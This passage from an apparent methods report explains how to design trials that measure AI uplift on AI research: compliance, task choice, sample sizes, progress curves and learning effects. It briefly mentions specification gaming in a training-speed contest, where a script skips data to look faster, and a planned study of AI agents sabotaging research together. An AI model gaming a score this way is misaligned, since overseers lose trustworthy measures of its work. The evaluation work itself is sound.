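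METR is also exploring methods that need no comparison arm, such as questionnaires, automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents, and tests of the model working alone.

### Participants who secretly use AI

Some people who stay in the comparison arm will use AI anyway. This was rare in METR's first trial, but AI saved those developers no time on average. The temptation is stronger when AI saves 18 hours on a single task.

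Suppose the researchers in the invented example submit all ten tasks but secretly use AI on the two that suit it best when the experimenters forbid it. The average time in the comparison arm falls to 4.4 hours, against 3.6 hours in the arm that allows AI, so the measured speed-up is 1.22x. That is slightly lower than if the researchers had never submitted those two tasks. Secret use is also harder to notice than unsubmitted tasks, because every task appears in the data with a plausible time.

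The standard statistical correction for broken assignments is to divide the measured saving by the difference in actual AI use between the arms. Here the measured saving is 0.8 hours per task, and researchers used AI on 100% of the tasks in one arm and 20% in the other, so the corrected saving is 0.8/0.8, or one hour. The true average saving is 4.4 hours. The correction recovers only the saving on the ordinary tasks, where people obeyed the rule. It would come much closer to the truth if people broke the rule at random, but they're most likely to break it where AI helps most. The analysts would also have to know how often people broke it.

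A developer can check its logs to see whether staff used its own models, but the logs won't show whether they used a rival's chatbot on a private phone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends defining in advance what counts as following the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks those who run uplift trials to monitor compliance and report what they did to prevent breaches.

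Defining AI use for the comparison arm is unusually awkward at an AI company because the researchers study AI. Someone testing a model has to run it, and may also need it to produce training data or grade another model's answers. The rule would have to allow those uses but forbid asking the model for help with the analysis. It would also have to cover AI summaries in search results and code that a colleague wrote with AI the week before.

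Several of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed preferred giving participants reasons to comply over relying on surveillance alone. A company could pay the full fee for any task participants complete by the rules, however long it takes, and combine this with the amnesty for people who admit to cheating. Excluding the admitted cases would not correct the result. In the example, it would raise the measured speed-up from 1.22x to 1.39x, because the tasks that suit AI best would still be missing from the comparison arm. Analysts could partly fill that gap with each participant's forecast, made before assignment, of how long the task would take without AI.

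## Choosing a research task short enough to run

Former lab researchers might agree to work without AI for a few days, but most AI research projects take weeks or months. The experimenters therefore need a task that fits into the trial and still resembles research. They can let participants work on their own projects, give everyone the same task, or use a short part of a longer project. METR tried giving everyone the same task in a pilot published in November 2026.

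### Why whole projects don't fit

Much of a project's length comes from waiting. After an exercise in which three METR researchers pretended to have much stronger AI, Kwa (2026) sketched a future project on whether AI agents could sabotage research together. The project would take about 42 days, with only about eight hours of work by agents. The rest includes ten days of training runs, six days of checks by human contractors and two weeks of outside review, some of it in parallel. An agent would build the test and its infrastructure in three hours, a job that would have taken at least two weeks in 2024. If two weeks means 80 working hours, that job would be about 27 times as fast. The whole project would be only 1.33 times as fast, because it would have taken about 56 days in 2024. A trial would have to follow each project for two months to measure that difference, and one delayed training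 run could hide it.

Many projects also fail for reasons unrelated to the tool. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. METR (2026) interviewed two of its most prolific contributors, whose answers implied that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

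When most ideas fail, a trial can miss even a large speedup. Suppose an idea takes two days to test and one idea in five works. In ten working days a researcher can test five ideas, which gives a 67% chance that at least one works. With a model that doubles the pace, the researcher can test ten, and the chance rises to 89%. In a trial with ten people in each arm, about seven would succeed without the model and about nine with it. Luck could easily produce or reverse a gap that small.

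Checking a result can cost more than producing it. METR points out that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to learn how well a new training method works on a frontier model. Tests on small models are much cheaper, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. The value of a result can also take a long time to appear. Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, was invented for the NanoGPT speedrun, and other developers later adopted it widely. A trial that scored Muon by the seconds it saved in the contest would have missed most of its value.

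### Participants' own projects

Researchers' own projects are the most realistic option. METR used developers' own projects in both of its trials with software developers and measured how long each task took. This worked because the tasks were short enough for each developer to complete many. A researcher who finishes one project in a month provides only one completion time, and can't repeat the project under the other condition. Comparing completion times between researchers helps little, because one may be hunting for a bug while another designs a training method.

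Even this option misses most of AI's effect on the choice of question. METR's developers had to describe each task before the coin flip that decided whether they could use AI, because otherwise they could have picked different tasks depending on the result. That rule keeps the comparison fair, but it prevents the trial from detecting whether AI leads people to better questions. To detect that, the experimenters would have to assign AI access first, let people choose their work freely, and have graders judge the value of what they produce.

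### One fixed task for everyone

With a fixed task, every participant has the same starting code, hardware and scoring rule, so differences in results no longer come from differences between projects. The score can also be a continuous number, such as how fast a program runs. METR notes that such a score gives more information per attempt than a pass or fail, so experimenters need fewer attempts to tell two models apart.

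A good short research task is hard to find. METR's criteria for choosing optimisation problems include steady progress instead of rare breakthroughs, results that are easy to check, and a clear measure of success. The model's training data should not include the problem or later solutions to it. This is especially important when a trial compares two models, because the newer one has usually been trained on more recent text. If only the newer model was trained on a published solution, the trial will show uplift that would disappear on a new problem. A company could avoid this by basing the task on a private script that it has kept out of the training data.

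Random variation in the score can also favour the newer model. Suppose repeated timings of the same program vary with a standard deviation of 1%. A participant who tries 20 useless changes and keeps the fastest timing will see an apparent gain of about 1.9%. After 100 useless changes, the apparent gain is about 2.5%. A model that makes it easier to try changes will therefore look better even if none of the changes work. In METR's own tests of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR reran the agents' final programs.

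The remedy is to rerun every final version many times. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest, in which the goal is to train an image classifier quickly. Each solution is scored by running it 200 times. "Specification gaming" means exploiting a loophole in the scoring rule. For example, a training script will run in half the time if it skips half the data, so the rule also has to require that the trained model is as good as before.

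Fixed tasks can be inexpensive to run. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000 for 50 tasks that each take a person with AI about an hour, and up to ten times as much with experts in fields such as AI research. It saves money by replacing the comparison arm with an estimate of how long each task would take without AI, such as 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. Any error in that estimate makes the calculated speed-up wrong by the same proportion. If a programmer with AI finishes the interpreter in ten hours, the calculated speed-up is 8x, but if the job would really have taken 120 hours without AI, the true speed-up is 12x.

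A fixed task leaves out the work of choosing a question, deciding that it is worth answering, and finding a way to measure the answer, because the experimenters have already done that work.

### A slice of a longer project

A company could take a finished project from its archive, give participants the code and results as they stood halfway through, and ask them to analyse the data or propose the next experiment. Graders who don't know which model a participant used could score the answer against a list of points written in advance. They could also compare it with the original team's later results. Of the three options, only this one tests a researcher's judgement mid-project without waiting for the project to end.

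The original results are an imperfect answer key because if a participant proposes a better experiment than the one the team ran, nobody knows how it would have turned out. Finished projects are also more likely to have succeeded than abandoned ones, so an archive of them contains too few dead ends. The slices also leave out how one stage affects later ones, such as when a researcher loses time on Thursday because of a careless decision on Monday.

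Several slices of a project could cover different kinds of work, but averaging their speed-ups would overstate the speed-up for the whole project. Suppose that coding takes 40% of a project and becomes 5x as fast, analysis takes 30% and becomes 1.5x as fast, and the remaining 30% is waiting, which stays the same. The average speed-up, weighted by these shares, is 2.75x. But the project would take 0.4/5 + 0.3/1.5 + 0.3 = 0.58 of its former time, which is a speed-up of only 1.72x.

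### METR's fixed-task pilot

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, and AI researchers do it routinely.

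People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. This figure is best treated as a first estimate, because METR describes the work as a pilot of the method and presents it in a series of notes that it calls unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research.

The design avoids the problem that spoiled METR's late-2025 trial, because nobody had to work without AI. It also means that the 1.8x gain is relative to using Opus 4.6 rather than working without AI. Anthropic released at least one other model, Opus 4.8, between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, so a company that compared Fable 5 with its immediate predecessor would probably have found a smaller gain.

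The pilot took eight hours per person, and this short length is its most encouraging feature for a company preparing a release, which could reasonably ask that much of busy staff or a well-paid outsider. But each person can attempt the script only once, because someone who has already found the improvements can't start afresh with the other model, so differences in skill between participants don't cancel out.

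### Reading a speed-up from two progress curves

The 1.8x comes from comparing the two groups' progress over time. The experimenters track each participant's best valid result so far and average these results within each group to draw two curves. They then find when the newer model's group first reached the older model's group's final level, and divide the total time by the time this took. In METR's pilot this is 8/4.4, or about 1.8.

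The following invented figures are for a script that takes 60 minutes to run at the start.

| Hours of work | Script's running time, older model | Script's running time, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1 | 54 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 2 | 50 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 4 | 45 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 8 | 40 minutes | 36 minutes |

The older model's group takes eight hours to cut the script's running time to 40 minutes, and the newer model's group takes four, a speed-up of 2x. To cut it to 50 minutes, the groups take two hours and half an hour, a speed-up of 4x. The newer model finds the easy improvements quickly and then slows down, so a trial that stopped after two hours would have measured a speed-up of 4x instead of 2x. The final scripts differ by only 10% in running time, which neither speed-up measures.

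A small error in the scores can cause a large error in the speed-up, because the curves flatten as improvements become harder to find. If the newer model's scripts all took one minute longer than the table shows, its group would reach 40 minutes after five hours and the speed-up would be 1.6x. If they took one minute less, the speed-up would be about 2.3x.

Flat curves can also exaggerate a speed-up. Suppose the older model's group had reached the 40-minute level after five hours and made no further improvement in the last three. Dividing eight by four would still give 2x, but the group needed only five hours, so the correct figure is 1.25x. Experimenters should therefore use the time at which each group first reached the level, and publish the whole curves so that readers can see how the result changes with the level chosen. Experimenters still can't tell how much longer the older model's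 group would have needed to reach 36 minutes, because it never got there.

### Three ways to count time and cost

METR's pilot counted active human time, the hours a person spends working on the task. Elapsed time also includes the hours when only machines are working. When one person directs several agents, either measure can rise while the other falls, and the cost of computing may not follow either.

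A researcher with the older model might work closely with one agent and finish in a long day. With the newer model, the researcher might start several agents in the evening and read their results the next morning. In this example, labour costs $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for NanoGPT contributors, and compute costs $300 with the older model and $2,400 with the newer one.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model | Speed-up or cost ratio |
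|---|---|---|---|
| Active human time | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2x |
| Elapsed time | 10 hours | 16 hours | 0.63x |
| Labour and computing | $1,500 | $3,000 | 0.5x |

The newer model halves the demands on the researcher, but the result arrives later and costs twice as much. Computing's share of the cost is realistic. When METR let agents work alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, though METR thought its setup was probably inefficient. A model may also deliver the result sooner without reducing the demands on the researcher, for example if four agents test four ideas in the same afternoon but the researcher spends just as long reading what they produced.

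Active human time is the natural measure for OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns how much a model helps each researcher. It is less suitable for thresholds about the pace of AI progress, which depends on when results arrive and how many experiments the company's chips can run. METR prefers to measure progress against total spending, because a company choosing between people and agents pays for both and for their experiments. Converting that spending back into hours is awkward when most of it goes to computing.

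Active time is also hard to record when people do other work while an agent runs, as some developers did in METR's late-2025 trial. In a trial with a fixed task, experimenters can forbid other work during the session and check the agents' logs. This makes the record more accurate, but it excludes the gain from doing other work while the agents run.

The choice of measure is unusually important for an optimisation task. In Kwa's exercise, the imagined agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work overnight, but only on very suitable jobs, such as optimising a well-defined metric. On such a task, a strong enough model could bring active human time close to zero. The speed-up in active time would then be enormous, but it would be weak evidence about the rest of research. A trial should at least set the same limits on elapsed time and computing for both groups, and report both alongside active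 human time.

### From a faster script to open-ended research

Making a training script faster is real AI research. If a company cuts a script's running time from 60 minutes to 40, it can run the script 1.5 times as often on the same chips. A shortage of computing power limits how much AI progress speeds up when researchers work faster, so this kind of improvement may be worth more than the working time it saves.

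A short optimisation task favours AI in ways that much research does not. The score shows at once whether a change helped, and small adjustments can produce a good result. In the image-classifier contest, most of the gains by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came from shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable went further and introduced new ideas. METR itself warns that using problems that are easy to measure could overstate how useful agents are, and that many parts of AI research have no existing number to maximise.

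Evidence from models working alone supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who judged none of them useful. METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar on this task, compared with clearly below it a year earlier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for employees on its real work tasks. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gives early evidence that AI cannot yet do so.

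A person working with a model can supply the judgement it lacks, so these results don't rule out large gains for human researchers on open-ended work. But they suggest the gains will be smaller there, because the person still has to do more of the work. METR's 1.8x is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how much Fable 5 improves on Opus 4.6 across research as a whole.

How much the pilot overstates the overall speedup depends mostly on the work it didn't cover. Suppose that optimisation with a clear score takes up 30% of researchers' time with the older model, and the newer model makes it 1.8 times as fast. If the newer model doesn't speed up the other 70%, research as a whole goes about 1.15 times as fast. If it makes the rest 1.2 times as fast, research as a whole goes about 1.33 times as fast. A company with time for only one more experiment would therefore learn more from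 testing a few slices of research that require judgement, such as diagnosing a failed training run or choosing the next experiment, than from a second optimisation task.

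## Working out how many researchers a trial needs

On any set of tasks, some participants will finish early and others will get stuck, with or without the new model. The trial needs enough attempts to separate the model's effect from this ordinary variation. A standard formula gives the number based on the speed-up the company wants to detect and how much completion times vary when the model makes no difference. That variation is hard to know in advance for AI research, and METR's early-2025 trial is one of the few sources for an estimate.

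### The formula

A model that cuts a two-hour task to one hour and a 20-hour task to ten has halved both, but the second saving counts ten times as much in a plain average. Analysts therefore usually compare the logarithms of completion times. Halving a task's time lowers the natural logarithm of that time by 0.69, however long the task was. The difference between the two arms' average log times is the logarithm of the speed-up factor, which is 0.69 for 2x, 0.41 for 1.5x and 0.18 for 1.2x.

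The log comparison gives a different result from adding up hours if the model helps some tasks far more than others. In the earlier invented example, where two long tasks in ten suited AI very well, total time fell by a factor of 2.22. The log comparison gives a factor of 1.89 because it doesn't give those two tasks extra weight for being long. A company that cares about total hours should report both figures.

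Variance measures how much the log times differ within one arm, as the average squared distance from the arm's mean. Below, "spread" means the square root of the variance, the standard deviation (σ), which is easier to picture.

With *n* tasks in each arm, luck typically shifts the measured gap between the arms by σ√(2/*n*), which is called the standard error. By the usual 5% convention, a result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the probability that a trial gets a significant result when the effect is real. To have 80% power, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, or 2.80 in total. Setting the logarithm of the speed-up factor *s* equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

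tasks per arm = 15.7 × σ² / (ln *s*)².

The constant 15.7 is 2 × 2.80² and assumes 80% power, which means one trial in five will miss a real effect of the planned size. To miss only one in ten, the company needs a constant of 21.0, and so a third more tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005. At 80% power, that raises the constant to 26.6, about 70% more than at the usual level of 0.05.

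### How much completion times vary

In METR's early-2025 trial, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in task time with AI was 2% to 39%. The logarithms of 1.02 and 1.39 are 0.020 and 0.329, so the interval is 0.31 wide on the log scale. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.079. The trial had an average of 123 tasks per arm, and solving 0.079 = σ√(2/123) gives a standard deviation of about 0.62 on the log scale.

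At that spread, if a typical task takes ten hours, about two-thirds of tasks of that kind will take between 5.4 and 18.6 hours, and one in 20 will take less than 3 hours or more than 34. This variation remained after Becker and colleagues adjusted for the developers' own forecasts of each task's length. Most of the other ways they calculated the interval gave similar results, but one that allowed for the choice of developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider interval, so 0.62 may be slightly low.

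The time taken could vary more for longer research tasks, because an idea may fail or a training run may crash. The right-hand column below is based on an assumed spread of 1.0, at which two-thirds of tasks that typically take ten hours would take between 3.7 and 27 hours.

| Speed-up to detect | Tasks per arm, spread 0.62 | Tasks per arm, spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 13 | 33 |
| 1.8x | 18 | 46 |
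| 1.5x | 37 | 96 |
| 1.2x | 182 | 473 |

These figures assume 80% power, a 5% significance level and tasks with independent results. In the smallest trials, experimenters should add about one task per arm, because they have to estimate the spread of results from few observations.

The 1.0 is a guess, and long tasks may vary less than short ones. If a two-week project consisted of 40 unrelated two-hour jobs, each with a spread of 0.62, the fast and slow jobs would largely cancel out and the project's total time would vary by only about 11%. Research projects vary more than this because one wrong assumption on the first day can spoil everything that follows. It is unclear how close a real project comes to either extreme, but a company could find out with little effort from its own records of planned and actual project times.

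In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, the 50 attempts to reproduce published results give a much lower figure. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with an AI agent. The standard error of that ratio was 0.09 on the log scale, which implies a spread of roughly 0.32. At that spread, ten tasks per arm would be enough to detect a 1.5x speed-up.

AI research is unlikely to be so predictable. The agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions with almost no human help, so those times depended little on the person. A three-hour limit also cut off the slowest manual attempts, which makes the times look more alike than they are. A standard error based on five people is also unreliable. The range from 0.62 to 1.0 is safer for planning.

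The 1.8x row matches the gain in METR's fixed-task pilot. If one-day attempts vary as much as METR's software tasks, a trial would need 36 people to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gain, and paying them $150 an hour would cost $43,200. The formula is only a rough guide here, because METR derived the 1.8x from two progress curves instead of completion times.

### What two-week tasks would cost

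Suppose a company wants to detect a 1.5x speed-up on tasks that take two weeks. The estimates below assume 80 hours per attempt, one attempt per person, and METR's early rate of $150 an hour. They leave out the cost of computing.

| | Spread 0.62 | Spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| People, both arms together | 74 | 192 |
| Hours of work | 5,920 | 15,360 |
| Pay | $888,000 | $2,304,000 |

The hours are slightly too high, because people with the faster model would finish early. If they took 53 hours instead of 80, the smaller trial would cost about $740,000.

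Most academics cannot afford these sums. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of experts in AI safety and ethics, describes a researcher who lost a grant and had to abandon a complete proposal for a $300,000 experiment on how people interact with AI. Another interviewee put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. A frontier developer, however, can easily afford $2 million for evidence about a major release. Even at $500 an hour, the smaller trial would cost about $3 million.

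Researcher time is the tighter limit. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had access to the model for ten business days. A two-week task would fill that window, so every participant would have to start on the first day and nobody could do a second task. If 30% of suitable researchers volunteer, roughly the rate in the studies described earlier, the company needs about 250 suitable researchers for the smaller trial and 640 for the larger one. At a company with 300 researchers, the smaller trial would occupy a quarter of them for the two weeks before a release. If participants stayed on their own projects, the company would keep some of that work, but the projects in the comparison arm would slow down.

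A developer's own staff can often use a model before outside evaluators can, which would relax the limit somewhat. Shorter tasks help more. If the spread stays at 0.62, a trial with one-day tasks still needs 74 attempts to detect a 1.5x speed-up, but it costs $88,800 in pay, takes one day from each person, and can run in several batches.

Trials with non-experts don't face this shortage. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* had 527 teams across four kinds of weapon and three experimental conditions, an average of about 44 teams per combination. A frontier developer would struggle to find 44 researchers per arm for even one comparison.

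### Showing that a speed-up is below a threshold

Suppose a company recruits only twelve people, puts six in each arm, gives each person one task, and measures a speed-up of 1.3x. With a spread of 0.62, the standard error is 0.36 and the confidence interval runs from 0.64x to 2.6x. A correction for the small sample widens the interval to between 0.6x and 2.9x.

The interval includes both 1x and 2x, so the trial has neither detected a speed-up nor ruled out a doubling. To rule out 2x with the equivalence testing described earlier, the company needs an interval entirely below 2x.

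A trial for that purpose needs a different number of people, because the number depends on how far the true speed-up is from the threshold rather than from 1x. In the formula, the threshold divided by the true speed-up replaces *s*. If the true speed-up is 1.5x and the threshold is 2x, the ratio is 1.33 and the trial needs 73 tasks per arm. The table gives the numbers for an 80% chance of success at a spread of 0.62.

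| True speed-up | Tasks per arm to detect a speed-up | Tasks per arm to rule out 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 182 | 24 |
| 1.3x | 88 | 33 |
| 1.5x | 37 | 73 |
| 1.8x | 18 | 544 |

At a spread of 1.0, each trial needs about 2.6 times as many researchers. A company whose model gives a small speed-up can show with a fairly small trial that the speed-up is below 2x, even if it can't show that there is any speed-up at all. If the model gives a 1.8x speed-up, a small trial will detect the gain, but no feasible trial will show that it is below 2x. In that case, the company would do better to assume that the model has crossed the 2x threshold.

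A trial planned only to detect a speed-up can easily fail both to detect one and to rule out a larger one. Thirteen tasks per arm are enough to detect a 2x speed-up, but if the true speed-up is 1.5x, a trial of that size has a 38% chance of detecting a gain and a 22% chance of ruling out 2x. In the remaining 40% of cases, the interval includes both 1x and 2x, so the company learns very little.

Small trials also exaggerate the effects they do detect. With six people per arm, a measured speed-up must be about 2x to count as significant. If the true speed-up is 1.3x, every significant speed-up from such a trial will be far too high. This is probably one reason why, as *Principles and Guidelines* reports, repeated studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. The guidelines recommend publishing the exact p-value with the effect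 size and interval, and describing the evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant.

The 2x in these calculations is a speed-up of researchers' work, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Cotra's rough model, described earlier, implied that researchers would have to get at least four times as much done before that pace doubled. The trial with twelve people rules out a 4x speed-up, since its interval stops at 2.9x even with the small-sample correction. So a modest trial can show that a company is well short of a distant threshold, provided that the tasks represent all of its research and the conversion from work to progress is about right, neither of which is easy to establish. Ruling out 4x also gets harder as models improve. If researchers already work 2.5 times as fast as they would without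 AI, it takes 28 tasks per arm at a spread of 0.62 and 72 at a spread of 1.0.

### Getting more from each participant

A trial needs far fewer people if each works in both conditions. Suppose the spread is 1.0 and half of the variance comes from constant differences between fast and slow people, which this design cancels out. A trial that assigns each person to one condition needs 192 people to detect a 1.5x speed-up. If each person does one task with the model and one without, 48 people and 96 tasks are enough. For two-week tasks, the pay falls from $2.3 million to about $1.15 million, but the trial takes four weeks instead of two. Practice on the first task may also affect the second.

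Adjusting for forecasts removes another part of the variation. If a task took 30 hours and the researcher had expected 28, its length is little evidence of the model's effect. In METR's early-2025 trial, the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6, so forecasts explain about 36% of the variance (0.6 squared) if the correlation is similar on the log scale. Without the forecasts, the spread would have been about 0.78 instead of 0.62, and a trial would need 58 tasks per arm instead of 37 to detect a 1.5x speed-up. Forecasting takes a few minutes per task. The 0.62 already includes this reduction, so a company planning from that figure can't apply it again. Participants must also make their forecasts before they learn which condition they are in, because otherwise the model could influence the forecasts.

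These two savings overlap. Becker and colleagues found that after they adjusted for forecasts, each developer's general speed explained little of the remaining variation in completion times. Slow developers presumably forecast longer times, so the forecasts already reflect their speed. When everyone does the same task, forecasts can't reflect differences in the work, so experimenters could instead adjust for how long each person takes on a short warm-up task.

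Pooling several trials also narrows the interval. The usual method weights each result by one over its squared standard error, so precise results count for more. In METR's late-2025 trial, times were 18% shorter for returning developers and 4% shorter for new ones. The standard errors, calculated from the published intervals, are 0.144 and 0.063 respectively. Combining the two results gives times 6% shorter, which agrees with the 6% that TFD found in the whole sample. This is a speed-up factor of 1.07x, with an interval from 0.95x to 1.20x.

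That interval excludes a 1.5x speed-up, but it doesn't account for the tasks that developers withheld, so pooling made it narrower without making it more trustworthy. This problem is worse for a company trying to prove that a speed-up is small than for one trying to prove that it exists, because the missing tasks make the speed-up look smaller.

Pooling also requires that the trials measure roughly the same thing. A company could run the same tasks at four successive releases, with ten people per arm each time, and estimate the average gain per release almost as well as from one trial with 40 per arm. But the company could not determine from that average whether the latest model brought an unusually large gain.

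Finally, a company can combine the trial's result with what it already believed. Suppose that before the trial with twelve people, its experts thought the speed-up was about 1.4x and were 95% sure that it was between 0.95x and 2.1x. Combining their estimate with the trial's, using the same weighting as for two trials, gives 1.38x, with a range from 0.98x to 1.94x. The company can now say that 2x is unlikely, but the experts' opinion had more than three times the weight of the trial. If they had been much less sure, with a range from about 0.5x to 3.7x, the combined range would extend to nearly 2.4x and 2x would still be possible.

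Prior estimates are most defensible when they come from earlier trials on similar tasks and least defensible when they come from the company's own staff, because METR's first group of developers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. At a minimum, the company should write down its estimate before the trial and publish the result calculated both with and without it.

### Repeated tasks and extreme results

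Giving each person more tasks is a good way to increase the sample if the experimenters assign each task to a condition separately. It helps much less if they assign each person to a condition, because the same skill, habits and project affect all of a person's tasks and make them resemble one another.

Statisticians measure the resemblance between one person's results by the share of the variance that comes from differences between people. If that share is ρ and each person does *m* tasks, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many tasks as the simple formula gives. With ten tasks per person and an assumed share of 30%, the factor is 3.7. Detecting a 1.5x speed-up at a spread of 0.62 then takes about 137 tasks per arm instead of 37, so each arm needs 14 people rather than the four that the simple formula implies. At that share, each person provides as much information as at most 1/0.3,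 or about 3.3, independent observations, however many tasks they do.

METR's experience suggests the share may be well below 30% if the analysis adjusts for forecasts. At 10%, seven people per arm would be enough. But people can differ in how much the model helps them, and their forecasts may not capture this. In METR's first trial, three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI and the rest were faster. Assigning each task separately gives a good estimate of the average effect for the people who took part, but with few participants it is unclear how well that average applies to the rest of the company.

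Finding out who benefits most takes far more data than measuring the overall speed-up. Suppose a company wants to know whether its senior researchers gain 1.5 times as much from the model as its junior ones. With half of the participants in each group, it needs four times as many tasks as it would to detect an overall speed-up of 1.5x, or nearly 150 per arm at a spread of 0.62. This matters for OpenAI's High threshold, which refers to every researcher, because an average can hide a large gain among a few. When Becker and colleagues split their results by calendar month, the intervals for January and May were so wide that one end corresponded to a slowdown of roughly 1,800%.

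A few extreme results can similarly distort the overall estimate. Suppose a trial would have measured 1.3x, but one person in the tested model's arm runs into an obscure bug and takes ten times as long as they otherwise would have. With six people per arm, the log comparison gives 0.89x, an apparent slowdown. Comparing plain average times would give 0.52x if the others in that arm all took the same time. With 37 people per arm, the same bug lowers the log estimate only to 1.22x. Removing the affected person after seeing the result would be just as bad, since experimenters are more likely to look for reasons to exclude someone when they dislike the result. They should decide beforehand which mishaps justify exclusion, such as a power cut, and apply the rule to both arms.

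A time limit also controls extreme results, but it can bias the estimate. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, five of the 25 manual attempts reached the three-hour limit, and none of the attempts with an agent did. Recording those five as taking three hours makes the manual arm look faster than it was, so the 2.11x estimate is probably too low. Analysts can instead use methods from medical statistics that treat these times as "at least three hours", which keeps the slow attempts in the data without counting them as finished.

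## Allowing for learning and still meeting the release date

The company wants the result before it releases the model, so the trial as a whole has a time limit too. But researchers may need weeks to discover what a new model is good for, and a trial that lasts a day or two measures how much the model helps people who are new to it. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A company is very unlikely to delay a finished model by six months for a trial.

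### Four things that change with time

Learning effects differ in direction, so a longer trial doesn't correct all of them.

| What changes | Error in a short trial before release | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| People get better at the task | Either direction, depending on which condition comes first | Random order, or a warm-up task |
| People get better at using the tool | Uplift looks too small | Practice before the measured tasks |
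| People get worse at working without AI | Uplift looks too large against a 2024 baseline | The previous model as the comparison |
| Programmers build better software around the model | Uplift looks too small | A repeat some months after release |

Practice on the task helps people in both arms, and random order keeps the trial from attributing that improvement to the model. Practice can still change how much the model helps. In METR's early-2025 trial, Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on kinds of work they already knew well. People who spend weeks on one task may therefore need the model less by the end.

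Most of the loss of unaided skill happens before the trial begins, so a shorter trial doesn't avoid it. A long trial can make it worse if people use AI every day for a month and then have to do comparison tasks without it.

The software around a model includes code editors, programs that let it run experiments, and instructions that tell it how a project works. In a METR post, an organiser of a biology trial notes that outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a model more useful. A trial before release has to use the tools available by then, many of which were designed for older models.

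A short trial can end before people have learned the tool, and it gives them little reason to set the tool up properly. Domenic, a programmer in METR's first trial, worked on his tasks in March and April 2025. The code editor Cursor had made its agent mode the default only in February, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was still a preview. Domenic didn't write custom instructions for Cursor because he thought they weren't worth the effort for nine AI-allowed tasks spread over a few weekends, though he expected they would be in a daily job.

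### The dispute over experience in METR's first trial

Only 44% of the developers in that trial had used Cursor before, although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT. METR gave them basic training. Becker and colleagues looked for signs that inexperience explained the slowdown. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't. Leaving out up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks per developer made little difference. The slowdown also didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer with more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI.

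The software developer Simon Willison took that last result as a sign that AI coding tools take much longer to master than people expect, and that most of the trial's participants were still learning. Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead authors, replied that earlier trials had found speed-ups among developers with similar or less experience. Inexperience therefore can't easily explain why METR's result was different. Rush also pointed out that the speed-up of very experienced AI users could be inflated because they have become worse at working without AI. He agreed that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours, and that the trial provided little evidence about those.

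Domenic had little experience with coding agents but doubted that this explained the slowdown. He found agent mode easy to learn, and blamed the size of his project and the agents' mistakes.

The evidence for a large speed-up after 50 hours of Cursor use came from one developer. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that the record was wrong and that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks moves the estimate for the most experienced group from about a 25% speed-up to roughly zero.

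The data are evidence against a short learning curve, since a skill that takes a week or two to acquire should have shown up within 50 hours, but they don't rule out a long one. The participants also worked with a single assistant on one task at a time, and supervising several agents may take longer to learn. METR's late-2025 trial can't isolate the effect of practice, because its ten returning developers had better models and better tools as well as more months of practice.

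### How much a short trial could miss

If a user's speed-up rises evenly from 1.0x to 1.6x over the first 100 hours with a new model and then levels off, it will be 1.048x after eight hours and will average about 1.02x over those eight hours. With as much variation as in METR's first trial, detecting so small a gain would take more than 10,000 tasks per arm.

| Practice before the trial | Length of the trial | Average speed-up measured |
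|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 1.02x |
| None | 80 hours | 1.24x |
| 40 hours | 8 hours | 1.26x |
| 100 hours | 8 hours | 1.60x |

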